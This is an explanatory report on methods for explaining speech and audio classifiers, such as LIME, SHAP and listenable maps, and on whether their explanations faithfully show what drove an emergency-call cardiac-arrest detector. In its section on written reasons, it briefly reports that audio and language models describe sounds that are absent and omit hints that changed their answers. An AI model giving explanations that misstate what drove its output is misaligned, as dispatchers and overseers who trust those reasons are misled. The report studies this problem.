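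Using the alert as a prompt to check could still work if a second person joined the call while the dispatcher kept asking questions. The alert could automatically notify a physician or senior dispatcher, who could listen to the caller directly and intervene if the patient's breathing sounded wrong. Neither the ambulance nor the CPR instructions would have to wait for the dispatcher and the second person to agree.

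The Oslo interviews also suggest how dispatchers told to check alerts might come to obey them instead. Dispatchers said they sometimes sent ambulances they considered unnecessary because following the protocol protected them from complaints. One recalled a supervisor saying that nobody gets credit for not sending an ambulance. Managers who want dispatchers to check alerts will therefore have to support those who send nothing after reassuring answers, even if the patient turns out to have been in cardiac arrest.

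## How predictions of speech and audio classifiers can be explained

A dispatcher can ask the caller another question whichever detector is used, but the reasons a system can give the dispatcher depend on what explanation methods can produce within seconds. Most of these methods produce an attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. The parts can be words, moments in the recording or separate sounds, and the choice of parts determines what the dispatcher would see or hear.

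The methods also need different kinds of access to the model. An ambulance service could run some of them without knowing how the model works, because they only compare its outputs for altered versions of a call. Others use the model's internal calculations, so running them in Copenhagen would require Corti's cooperation.

Delay matters as much as access. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial recognised arrests about 20 seconds after the alert, so an explanation that takes longer will usually arrive after the decision. If one run of a classifier takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 runs in sequence take ten seconds. A large model would take longer, while processing many altered calls in parallel would shorten the delay.

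### Deleting words from the transcript

The Copenhagen classifier receives a transcript, so words are the obvious parts to score. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the transcript, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its estimate.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
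4. Fit a linear model, which gives each word one score and predicts the classifier's estimate by adding up the scores of the words present.

The fit minimises the weighted error

Σ *w*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where the sum runs over the copies *z*, *f* is the classifier, *g* is the linear model and *w* is the weight. LIME also limits how many words get a score, so that a person can read the result.

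Suppose the only words in a call that affect the estimate are "unconscious", "blue" and "breathing". "Breathing" affects it because the caller insists that the man is breathing. The table gives invented estimates for every combination of these words, with a weight that halves for each word deleted.

| Words left in the transcript | Estimated probability of an arrest | Weight in LIME |
|---|---|---|
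| unconscious, blue, breathing | 60% | 1 |
| unconscious, blue | 80% | 1/2 |
| unconscious, breathing | 12% | 1/2 |
| blue, breathing | 2% | 1/2 |
| unconscious | 20% | 1/4 |
| blue | 8% | 1/4 |
| breathing | 2% | 1/4 |
| none of the three | 2% | 1/8 |

The linear model that best fits these rows gives "unconscious" a score of +46 percentage points, "blue" +35 and "breathing" −12. On the dispatcher's screen, "unconscious" and "blue" might appear in red and "breathing" in green.

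The negative score would be especially useful to a dispatcher who doubts the alert because the man is breathing. It shows that the software counted the remark about his breathing and that the other two words outweighed it.

The linear model is only an approximation, though. With all three words present, it predicts 57% instead of 60%, and with none it predicts −12%, which is impossible. These errors occur because "unconscious" and "blue" raise the estimate far more together than separately, which a sum of scores can't represent.

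SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, handles joint effects with a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation among players. For word *i* in a transcript of *n* words, the score is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, and |*S*| is the number of words in the set. This amounts to adding the words one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the estimate changes when word *i* arrives, and taking the average.

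Three words can be added in six orders. "Unconscious" adds 18 points in the two orders where it comes first, 72 when it follows only "blue", 10 when it follows only "breathing", and 58 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 39. The next table compares this with LIME and with the simplest method, which deletes one word from the full transcript and records the drop.

| Word | LIME | SHAP | Deleting this word alone |
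|---|---|---|---|
| unconscious | +46 | +39 | +58 |
| blue | +35 | +28 | +48 |
| breathing | −12 | −9 | −20 |
| Sum | 69 | 58 | 86 |

The three words together raise the estimate from 2% to 60%, and only the SHAP scores add up to those 58 percentage points. Deleting one word at a time counts the joint effect of "unconscious" and "blue" twice. This method can also undercount a word's effect when frightened callers repeat themselves. If the relative mentions blue lips three times, deleting any one mention may barely change the estimate, so all three would get scores near zero.

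Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that sum to the model's output, are zero for absent words, and never decrease when a change to the model makes a word contribute more. The proof concerns how to divide the output among the words, so it doesn't show that the model was right to respond to them. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights.

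The exact calculation needs a run for every combination of words, which is 8 runs for three words. A 75-second conversation may contain 200 words, and the number of combinations then has 61 digits, so programs run only a sample of them. One shortcut deletes the words one by one in a random order and then restores them one by one, which takes 401 runs, or about four seconds. Averaging over five such orders takes about 20 seconds.

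A service could save time by scoring phrases instead. Ten phrases have only 1,024 combinations, so the exact calculation would take ten seconds, and a phrase such as "not breathing" would be scored as a unit. The software could also start the calculation before the alert, when its estimate approaches the threshold.

LIME takes longer with more copies or a slower model. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies, whereas explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

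Word scores can also expose a flaw before a service starts using a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate. LIME showed that it relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A call classifier could have a similar flaw if it relied on a phrase that dispatchers use once they suspect cardiac arrest.

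### Heat maps of sound

A classifier trained on sound usually receives a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. An explanation can colour each cell by its contribution to the output.

The quickest way is to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the energy in each cell rose slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. But if the estimated probability is already close to 1, a slightly louder gasp barely raises it, so the gradient can be near zero even though the gasp produced the alert.

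Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoid this by starting from a baseline with no information, which for sound could be silence. The method raises the input in small steps from the baseline *x*′ to the actual recording *x* and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *F* is the model's output, *x*ᵢ is the energy in cell *i*, and α rises from 0 to 1. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the recording and the baseline. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the true integral, but how to choose the baseline remains an open question. Silence may not be a neutral baseline for an emergency call, because a long pause can be a bad sign.

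The method also works on text. With Corti's cooperation, the Copenhagen service could use it to score all 200 words of a conversation in the same 20 to 300 steps. That would take from a fraction of a second to several seconds, because each step includes a backward pass.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs only one backward run. It starts with the output and passes its value back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) applies it to spectrograms and to raw sound. Each neuron divides its relevance *R* among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

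*R*(*i*) = Σⱼ [ *z*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ *z*(*k*, *j*) ] × *R*(*j*)

where *z*(*i*, *j*) is what neuron *i* supplied to neuron *j* in the layer above. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 got two thirds of its input from one neuron and one third from another, they receive 0.4 and 0.2.

Relevance maps can show researchers which parts of the input a classifier relies on. *AudioMNIST* (2018) applied relevance propagation to networks that identified a speaker's gender and found that the one using spectrograms relied mainly on the lower frequencies.

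A dispatcher would learn much less from a heat map. It might show a bright patch between 300 and 900 hertz at 1:13, and the dispatcher would have to work out whether that was a gasp, a chair or a bus. In a photograph, an object in front hides whatever is behind it, so a highlighted region usually belongs to one thing. Sounds overlap, so one cell of a spectrogram can contain energy from both the patient and the traffic. A single sound can also occupy several separate regions. These methods are fast enough for a live call, but few dispatchers could read their output, even without time pressure.

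### Playing the sound that mattered

An audio classifier's predictions can be explained with audio. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) did this with *audioLIME*, which uses a source separation program to split a recording into components such as vocals, drums and bass. It then follows LIME's procedure, but switches components on and off instead of deleting words. The listener hears the components with the highest scores. For example, when a music tagger labelled a song "female vocalist", the top three components contained a woman singing.

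For an emergency call, the components would have to be sounds such as the caller's voice, the patient's breathing and a television. Haunschmid and colleagues note that separation programs handle only a few types of source and can add artefacts. An artefact that resembled a gasp would be dangerous on a cardiac arrest call.

A later paper on audioLIME, *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), acknowledges that the method can identify which component mattered but not which aspect of it. If audioLIME played back the caller's voice, the dispatcher wouldn't know whether the classifier had responded to the words or the panicked tone.

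The original experiments used 16,384 altered copies per explanation, which would take nearly three minutes at 10 milliseconds each. Four components that aren't divided into time segments have only 16 combinations, so a coarse explanation could be quick to produce once the separation program had finished.

*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) does not use predefined sources. Its method first learns a dictionary of 80 to 100 recurring sound patterns from the training recordings. It approximates a spectrogram *X* as the product *WH*, where *W* contains the patterns and *H* records when each one is active and how strongly. A second network takes the classifier's hidden layers (the calculations between input and output) as input and learns to produce an *H* that can be used both to reconstruct the recording and to reproduce the classifier's output with a simple formula.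 The formula gives each pattern a score, and the method plays the patterns whose score exceeds a threshold.

In a study by Parekh and colleagues, 15 people listened to audio explanations of predictions for real street recordings from New York and rated how well each explanation matched the predicted class. They preferred this method to a version of LIME for music, dogs and alert signals, preferred LIME for machinery impacts, and had no clear preference for the other classes, including human voices. The researchers observed that explanations for human voices still contained other sounds, which suggests the method may work poorly for emergency calls.

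*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, by Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), also trains a second network on the hidden layers, but this one produces a mask *M* that keeps some cells of the spectrogram and removes the rest. Training minimises

λ₁ × loss(*f*(*M* ⊙ *X*), *y*) − λ₂ × loss(*f*((1 − *M*) ⊙ *X*), *y*) + *R*(*M*)

where ⊙ multiplies the pictures cell by cell and *y* is the class that the classifier chose. The first term rewards a mask if the classifier still chooses *y* from the part it keeps. The second rewards it if the classifier no longer finds *y* in the part it removes. The last term, *R*(*M*), favours small masks. The method finally turns the masked spectrogram back into sound, using the timing of the waves in the original recording.

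Fifteen listeners rated these explanations between 59 and 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 51 to 55 for those from Listen to Interpret. The listeners knew the predicted class in advance, so the ratings measure how well the sound fitted a given label. The classifier recognised everyday noises like barking dogs, and Paissan and colleagues did not test calls. A successor, *LMAC-TD* (2024), generates the waveform directly to improve sound quality.

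Training is the slow part of both methods. For a new call, they add little more than one run of the second network, so they could produce a clip almost immediately. The clip may still mislead, because the classifier might not make the same prediction from it. *AnomSep* (2026), which detects unusual sounds, avoids this problem by calculating its score from the same waveform that it plays to the user.

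Playback is the main obstacle to using audio explanations during a call. A dispatcher who listens to a three-second clip either misses three seconds of what the caller says or hears both at once. A physician or senior dispatcher who joined the call could listen more easily, and might find an amplified gasp more useful than any highlighted word.

### Silencing parts of the recording

Another group of methods edits the recording and marks the decisive moments on a timeline. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, divided clips into segments a tenth of a second long, replaced random stretches with silence or noise, and ran the classifier on 3,000 altered copies of each clip. They fitted several simple models to the results, including the ones used by LIME and SHAP. A random forest, which combines many decision trees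 and can represent joint effects that a linear model misses, performed best.

Every version located the spoken word "little" almost perfectly for a classifier trained to detect it. But Bolaños and colleagues tested only clips that the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas most cardiac arrest alerts are false. Running the classifier on 3,000 copies would also take half a minute at 10 milliseconds each.

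Dividing the audio into larger pieces reduces the number of runs. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for half-second windows in ten-second clips, using five audio language models, which answer written questions about sound. They had enough compute for 200 runs per clip, which covers fewer than five random orders, so they draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of clips. But a dispatcher needs an explanation of a single alert, and a 75-second call has 150 such windows and would need 301 runs for each order.

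The clips contained known sounds at known times, so Morais and colleagues could check where each model's evidence came from. In about 70% of the wrong answers, the scores were concentrated on the sound the question was about. A mark on the timeline at a gasp would therefore not show that the model had interpreted the gasp correctly.

Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, produce something that a dispatcher could read more easily. A speech recogniser finds where each word begins and ends. The method then silences one word at a time in the recording and measures the drop in the model's probability:

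*r*(word) = *f*(recording) − *f*(recording with the word silenced)

In one example, a model that controls household devices receives the spoken command "Turn up the bedroom heat". For the action "increase", the word "up" scores 0.545, "the" 0.260 and "turn" 0.250. For the location "bedroom", the word "bedroom" scores 0.997. The five scores for "increase" add up to 1.2, more than the largest possible probability, because deleting one word at a time counts joint effects more than once. The score for "the" is also hard to interpret, since the word has nothing to do with increasing anything.

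Pastor and colleagues apply the same idea to pitch, speed, echo and background noise. They change one of these by several amounts and average the effect on the prediction. Changing the pitch of the household command made almost no difference, while adding noise reduced the probability of the correct location by 0.97.

Silencing each word in turn could work during a call, because 200 words take 200 runs of the classifier, or two seconds, plus the time to locate the words. The results for pitch and noise would help a dispatcher less, because knowing that the alert would have disappeared on a noisier line gives no reason to believe or doubt it on this one. A service could use such results to check how well a classifier works on poor phone lines before introducing it.

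### Written reasons, similar calls and named signs

An audio language model could give its reason for an alert in a sentence, such as "the man is unresponsive and gasps about every ten seconds". Generating the sentence might take a second or two, and the dispatcher wouldn't have to interpret any scores. The sentence explains the alert only if the model that wrote it also raised the alert. A second model might summarize the call usefully, but it would have no information about why the classifier raised the alert.

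Even a model's explanation of its own answer can be made up. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, gave two models silent recordings. One often described sounds anyway, while the other frequently reported that it could hear nothing. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) finds that such models encode tone of voice internally but make too little use of it in their answers, so those answers may not reflect evidence that matters on an emergency call.

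*CoLMbo-SV* (2026), a system for verifying who is speaking, ties its written explanations to quantities measurable in the recording, such as pitch. An explanation for a prediction of cardiac arrest might similarly cite "eleven seconds between breaths". A program could check that figure against the audio before displaying it, and the dispatcher could check it by asking the caller to watch the patient's chest.

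Software could also explain a prediction with past cases, by searching an archive for the calls that most resemble the current one in the classifier's hidden layers. The search takes a fraction of a second, but a dispatcher has no time to read old calls. A single line such as "of the 20 most similar calls, 6 were arrests" might be enough. This track record for one kind of call could be more informative than the overall rate of 17.8%, but it doesn't show in what respect the calls are similar. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) warns that typical examples often assume knowledge that non-experts lack, which is a smaller problem for trained nurses.

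Concept methods explain a prediction in terms that the developers choose, such as "irregular breathing". *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes the procedure and applies it to software that grades spoken English. Researchers collect recordings with and without the concept, run the model on them, and train a simple classifier to separate the two groups by the activity in one hidden layer. The direction that separates them is the concept activation vector. If moving the layer's activity in that direction raises the output, the concept supports the prediction.

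Explaining a live call this way takes only one gradient per concept. The screen could show two or three familiar signs with a bar beside each, which a dispatcher could read at a glance. The developers would first have to label enough recordings of agonal breathing, and the screen could show only signs they had thought of. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) instead links individual neurons to named sounds, and notes that most explanation methods for audio only identify regions of the input.

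Language models can help find the concepts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) first locates the decisive moments in each clip and silences everything else. Six audio language models describe what remains, and another model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. This method is too slow to use during a call, but it could show a service what its classifier usually responds to.

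### One stage or two

The methods that can explain a prediction depend on whether the system has two stages, like Copenhagen's recogniser and classifier, or is a single model trained directly on sound.

When LIME and SHAP are applied to the words of a transcript, they explain only the second stage, the text classifier. They are quick because they don't rerun the speech recogniser, but they also don't reveal its errors. A dispatcher who heard the caller may notice that a highlighted word is wrong, but an investigator who has only the transcript will not.

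Explaining only the second stage also hides whatever the recogniser left out, such as pauses and tone of voice. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency calls from speakers with Caribbean accents, gives a call priority and asks a dispatcher to listen directly when the recogniser is unsure of the words and the caller's voice shows distress. A display that showed only highlighted words would hide the uncertainty that *TRIDENT* uses.

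How much information a transcript loses depends on the calls. *TriageSim* (2026) compared clean transcripts, automatically recognised ones and direct audio as inputs for sorting emergency patients by urgency, and the results matched the correct categories about equally well for all three. But its conversations were simulated from patient records and probably contain little of the gasping and panic that a transcript would miss.

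Other methods explain the first stage:

- *Listening with Attention* (2026) uses a recogniser's attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each moment of the recording, to trace every word back to the sound.
- *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compares such weights with maps made by altering the input and, as its title suggests, finds them only partly adequate.
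- *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) explains why a recogniser chose one word over another, for example "not" instead of "now".

A dispatcher would rarely have time for a second explanation of this kind. The recogniser's confidence in each highlighted word would be simpler to show, perhaps by printing doubtful words in grey.

To explain both stages together, a service can silence parts of the recording and rerun the recogniser and the classifier each time. This shows how the sound affects the alert, but it takes many more seconds. It can also make the result less clear, because recognisers use context and may transcribe the neighbouring words differently once one is missing. Gradients can't easily be traced from the classifier back to the sound, because the recogniser's choice of a word is discrete and has no gradient to measure.

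A classifier trained directly on audio can be explained from end to end with gradients, relevance propagation or listenable explanations, and it can use sounds such as a caller's gasp. Showing words to the operator requires a speech recogniser used only for the display, as in the method of Pastor and colleagues. The screen could therefore show a word the caller didn't say, even though the classifier responded to the sound and never used the transcript.

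The table compares the methods for a 75-second call with 200 words, at 10 milliseconds a run. "Outputs only" means a service could apply the method without the developer's help.

| Method | What the dispatcher gets | Access needed | Delay | Suitability for live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME or SHAP on words | Highlighted words or phrases | Outputs only | 4 to 50 seconds, less with parallel runs | Good for a few phrases |
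| Integrated gradients on words | Highlighted words | Model internals | Under a second to several seconds | Good |
| Gradients or relevance propagation on a spectrogram | Heat map | Model internals | Under a second to several seconds | Poor, because few dispatchers could read it |
| Silencing short stretches of sound | Marks on a timeline | Outputs only | 15 to 30 seconds | Doubtful |
| Silencing single words | Words with scores | Outputs only, plus a recogniser to locate words | About 2 seconds, plus locating the words | Possible |
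| Altering pitch, speed or noise | Effect of each change | Outputs only | Under a second for a few dozen changes | Poor, better for testing beforehand |
| audioLIME | Separated sounds | Outputs only, plus a separation program | Under a second to 3 minutes, plus separation | Poor, better for review |
| Listen to Interpret or Listenable Maps | Filtered sound | Hidden layers, plus a trained second network | Probably under a second, plus listening time | Possible for a second person on the call |
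| Audio language model | A written reason | The model that raised the alert | Perhaps 1 or 2 seconds | Easy to read, but the reason may be invented |
| Similar past calls | A count of how they turned out | Hidden layers and an archive | Under a second | Possible as a single line |
| Concept activation vectors | Named signs with a bar for each | Hidden layers and labelled recordings | Under a second | Possible, once developers have chosen the signs |

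## Whether these explanations report what drove the model

An explanation can make sense to a dispatcher and still be wrong about the model. Suppose the screen highlights "gasping" and "snoring", and the dispatcher asks about them, learns that the patient always snores heavily, and dismisses the alert. If the classifier actually responded to "unconscious" and "blue", the patient's snoring habit makes cardiac arrest slightly less likely but doesn't account for the words that triggered the alert.

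A wrong explanation does the most harm when the dispatcher uses it to overrule a true alert. It does little harm if the dispatcher follows the alert anyway, since an alert with no explanation would have led to the same action.

An explanation can be convincing even when the classifier has learned something irrelevant to its task. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. A classifier given only the silent portions was nearly 100% accurate, presumably because the recording conditions differed between patients and healthy speakers. A display that highlighted a patient's hesitant words would have looked plausible to a neurologist even if the classifier was relying on those recording conditions.

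### Deleting what scored highest

The usual test of faithfulness is to delete the parts of the input that an explanation scores highest and measure how far the model's estimate falls. In an invented example, the model's estimate for a call is 60%, and only four words in the call affect it. The table compares two explanations that rank these words differently.

| Words deleted so far | Order: gasping, snoring, unconscious, blue | Order: unconscious, blue, snoring, gasping |
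|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One | 58% | 18% |
| Two | 52% | 6% |
| Three | 12% | 3% |
| Four | 2% | 2% |
| Average | 37% | 18% |

The ranking that starts with "unconscious" has the lower average, so it is more faithful. An insertion test instead adds words to an empty transcript. Adding only "unconscious" and "blue" brings the estimate to 52%, while adding only "gasping" and "snoring" brings it to 6%.

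On real audio the differences are smaller. *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) applies a deletion test to recordings of children's breathing. Deleting the highest-scored patches first gave an average of 0.61, versus 0.72 for deleting patches at random. In the harder task of naming the type of sound, the averages were 0.51 and 0.69. The scores therefore contained real information about the model. Oddly, though, for normal breathing, blanking out patches attributed most of the effect to high frequencies that a filter had already almost emptied.

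Some explanation methods reflect what drove the model much better than others. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) removed one frequency band at a time from recordings of 14 kinds of machine. They checked whether the bands an explanation scored highest were those whose removal changed the model's output most. The rank correlation was 0.88 for occlusion, which blanks out small patches in turn, but only 0.53 for integrated gradients. For Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network, it averaged 0.54 but ranged from −0.25 for toy trains to 0.92 for toy cars. Buck and colleagues point out that their test favours occlusion, because the test and the method both remove parts of the sound.

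Listenable maps, which play back the part of the sound that mattered, have a similar advantage. Paissan and colleagues gave the classifier only the sound that a map kept and checked whether it still chose the same class. It did for 42% of noisy clips, compared with 2% to 33% for the other methods, and for 81% of clips that mixed two everyday sounds. But they had trained the maps for almost exactly this test. A map that kept the whole recording would score 100% and explain nothing, so a high score means little unless the map keeps only a small part of the sound. These maps kept about 5% of the spectrogram in related tests.

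The same experiments show that listeners can rate a less faithful explanation higher. Maps tuned for sound quality preserved the classifier's choice in 74% of the mixed clips, compared with 81% for the untuned maps, but listeners rated them 67 out of 100 rather than 64. With only 15 listeners, the difference in ratings could be chance. Still, an ambulance service that let dispatchers choose the display they liked best might get the less faithful one.

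### What silence does to a classifier

A classifier trained only on recordings without gaps may respond to the gap left when a sound is silenced. Deletion tests, and explanation methods that work by deletion, don't account for this because they rely on the assumption that silencing a sound only removes it.

García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, using 1,100 clips and three classifiers that each score 527 kinds of sound. None of their replacements for a clip's sound was neutral. When they silenced a clip entirely, two of the classifiers scored "silence" highest and the third scored "music" highest. Replacing the sound with noise produced "white noise" or "static", and replacing it with a steady average of the clip's own sound often produced "mains hum".

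They then silenced only parts of each clip. Between 41% and 77% of the resulting movement in the 527 scores was in directions other than the straight line between their values for the silent clip and for the original. If silencing only removed evidence, all of the movement would be along that line. An explanation of a single class can't show the movement in other directions.

Training a classifier partly on clips with sections blanked out can reduce the problem. Two of the classifiers differed only in whether they were trained this way. The training roughly halved how much the sideways movement varied within a clip when silence filled the gaps, but made little difference with the other replacements.

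Silencing a word leaves a gap that a classifier trained on call audio could mistake for the long pause between two gasps. The estimate might then rise even if the word was irrelevant, and the explanation would present that word as evidence against an arrest. A service could repeat the explanation with noise in place of silence and show only the words whose scores stay the same. The Copenhagen classifier is probably less vulnerable, because its rough transcripts already lack words that the speech recogniser missed.

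Another remedy is to delete the highest-scored parts from the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new model has at least been trained on recordings with gaps. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2019 benchmark of this kind in which many popular methods did no better than random scores. Listenable maps have done better than random scores in this kind of test. But the retrained model is not the one that raised the alert, and it may have learned to use clues that the original did not use.

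### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simpler test. Researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, often one layer after another, and regenerate the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the model had learned.

When Paissan and colleagues did this, their listenable maps soon lost their original focus, but Grad-CAM's maps stayed almost the same. Grad-CAM had been one of the better methods in their deletion tests, so a method can do fairly well on one test and fail another.

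*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* notes that LIME returns scores for any classifier, trained or untrained, and that they may look reasonable in both cases. Differences between the two appear only over many examples, so a dispatcher could not notice them from one alert. Even explanations that differ between trained and untrained classifiers can describe the model wrongly, because the difference shows only that they depend on the model.

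### Checking against a known cause

The most direct test uses recordings in which researchers know what the model should have responded to. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) used recordings of 630 people reading the same sentence. Linguists had marked where each phoneme, or single speech sound, begins and ends. For each phoneme a recogniser produced, LIME silenced random segments and ranked them by importance.

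The correct segment was among the three LIME ranked highest for 62% of phonemes, compared with 6% for a random ranking. Silencing only nearby segments raised this to 76%. Cutting the recording into equal 70-millisecond pieces raised it to 96%, but this figure is inflated because a phoneme often overlapped two pieces and either one counted as correct.

The explanations were worse for women. Plain LIME found the right segment for 54% of women's phonemes and 62% of men's, although everyone had read the same words. Only 30% of the speakers in the recogniser's training data were women. The best variant narrowed the gap, finding the right segment for 94% of women's phonemes and 96% of men's. A service that tested only average accuracy could miss such a difference, and callers with accents may face a larger one.

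Tests where the cause is known also show how unreliable deletion scores can be. On drum recordings, Bolaños and colleagues found that SHAP was the best method by a deletion score but the worst at locating the drum hits the model was counting. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a detector of faked voices. GradientSHAP, a variant of SHAP, did best when they covered the highest-scored moments with noise. But in recordings that were only partly fake, it was the only one of four methods to score the genuine stretches above the fake ones.

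These benchmarks still depend on the model having used the sounds people had marked. To be more certain of what the model used, Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the happy recordings in a set of emotional speech and trained a classifier on the result. It learned to treat coughs as a sign of happiness. Their best explanation method scored a moment inside the cough higher than a moment outside it about 92% of the time.

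### When methods disagree

When researchers don't know what caused a prediction, they often compare explanation methods with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements in which the rankings produced by supposedly interchangeable methods had median correlations below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, gradients measure the effect of slightly changing a sound, while deletion measures the effect of removing it, so the two can differ and both be right. Disagreement points to an error only if the methods use the same baseline and the same kinds of altered input.

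The choice of explanation method can reverse what a person concludes. For the fake-voice detector, Grad-CAM gave more weight to speech, while DeepSHAP gave more to the moments without speech. If an emergency service displayed only one of these explanations, its operators would not know that the other emphasized different parts of the audio.

Deletion scores may not be enough to decide which explanation to show. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods on recordings of 100 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease. When the classifier was given only the sound a method had highlighted, its prediction stayed the same about 82% of the time, whichever method was used. Yet the methods highlighted different parts of the spectrogram, and the researchers concluded that specialists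 would learn little from any of them.

The same method can also give different explanations for models trained in the same way. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained nine versions of a speech model for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. All were at least 99% accurate on average. They then compared the 20% of each recording that each method rated most important for each version. Even with the most consistent method, the overlap between two versions was usually less than half, compared with the fifth expected by chance.

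As with the brain-scan networks that LIME explained differently, the versions may really have used different clues. That seems likely for speaker recognition, because clues to a speaker's identity occur throughout a recording. Shen and colleagues found acceptable agreement only when they silenced whole words in a spoken-command task, which depends on a few words. This favours word highlights for a detector like Copenhagen's. It also means the service should repeat its tests whenever Corti retrains the classifier.

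### Faithful highlights of misheard words

A highlight can be faithful to the classifier and still show a word the caller never said, for example when the transcript has "blue" but the caller said "loo". A deletion test on the transcript would score this highlight as fully faithful.

The dispatcher may notice the error, but may also trust the screen over a half-heard remark. Corti's English system made one error for every three words. At that rate, the screen could often highlight misheard words, although a recogniser trained on emergency calls may make fewer errors on the words that matter most.

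To trace such errors, a service would have to explain the recogniser too. In *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) look for the smallest set of moments in a recording that is enough to produce the same transcript, and they test this on 100 recordings with three recognisers. An investigator could use it to find out which sound became "blue", but during a call it is quicker to ask the caller what colour the man's lips are.

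Audio language models can likewise locate the right sound and misinterpret it. Morais and colleagues also changed details that should not have affected the answer, such as the background noise. The models changed their answers in 9% to 20% of cases, even though the highlights in their explanations barely changed.

### Written reasons

An explanation written as a sentence is the easiest kind to read but one of the hardest to verify. In a common test of language models, researchers add a hint that a particular answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation would mention it. Models have often omitted the hint and given other plausible reasons. Models trained to reason step by step tend to mention hints more often, but far from always.

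Audio language models can also give correct answers that don't depend on the sound they seem to describe. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly detects a creaking door in a mixture of creaks and footsteps, but also reports one when it receives only the footsteps. If the model had cited the creak as its reason for the first answer, nobody could have told from that explanation that the footsteps alone were enough to produce it.

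Researchers can also edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as Mousavi and colleagues did with audio models. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

*Listen-to-Reason* (2026) avoids part of the problem by design. One component turns the sound into written descriptions and a transcript, and the component that answers questions receives only this text. Altering the descriptions changed the answers, so the answers depended on them. The Copenhagen detector has a similar advantage because its transcript contains everything the classifier could have used from the call, but the transcript doesn't show which words mattered.

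### A test on recorded emergency calls

None of these experiments used emergency calls, and results from other recordings may not carry over to them. Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025) found LIME's explanations more consistent across models than across datasets (*Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*).

An ambulance service could test whether explanations report what drove its own detector by inserting phrases into archived calls. It would take calls that stayed just below the alert threshold and add a phrase such as "his lips are blue", spoken in a similar voice. If the call then triggers an alert, the phrase made the difference, and the test should check whether the explanation highlights it. The phrase need not rank first, because other words may have contributed more. The service should also insert phrases that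 leave the estimate unchanged and count how often the explanation highlights those.

The phrases should go into the audio rather than the transcript, so that the recogniser's mistakes count too. Most of the resulting alerts would be false, as they are in live use. The software should get no more time for each explanation than it would have during a call, because a good result from 3,000 altered copies would not show that a quick version with 400 works.

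The service should score the explanations separately for each group of callers, including those with heavy dialects, those speaking another language and those on poor lines. If the explanation finds about 90% of the planted phrases, roughly 140 calls per group would measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. Missed arrests are too rare for such comparisons, but phrases can be planted in ordinary calls, and the archive has plenty of those.

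## Whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

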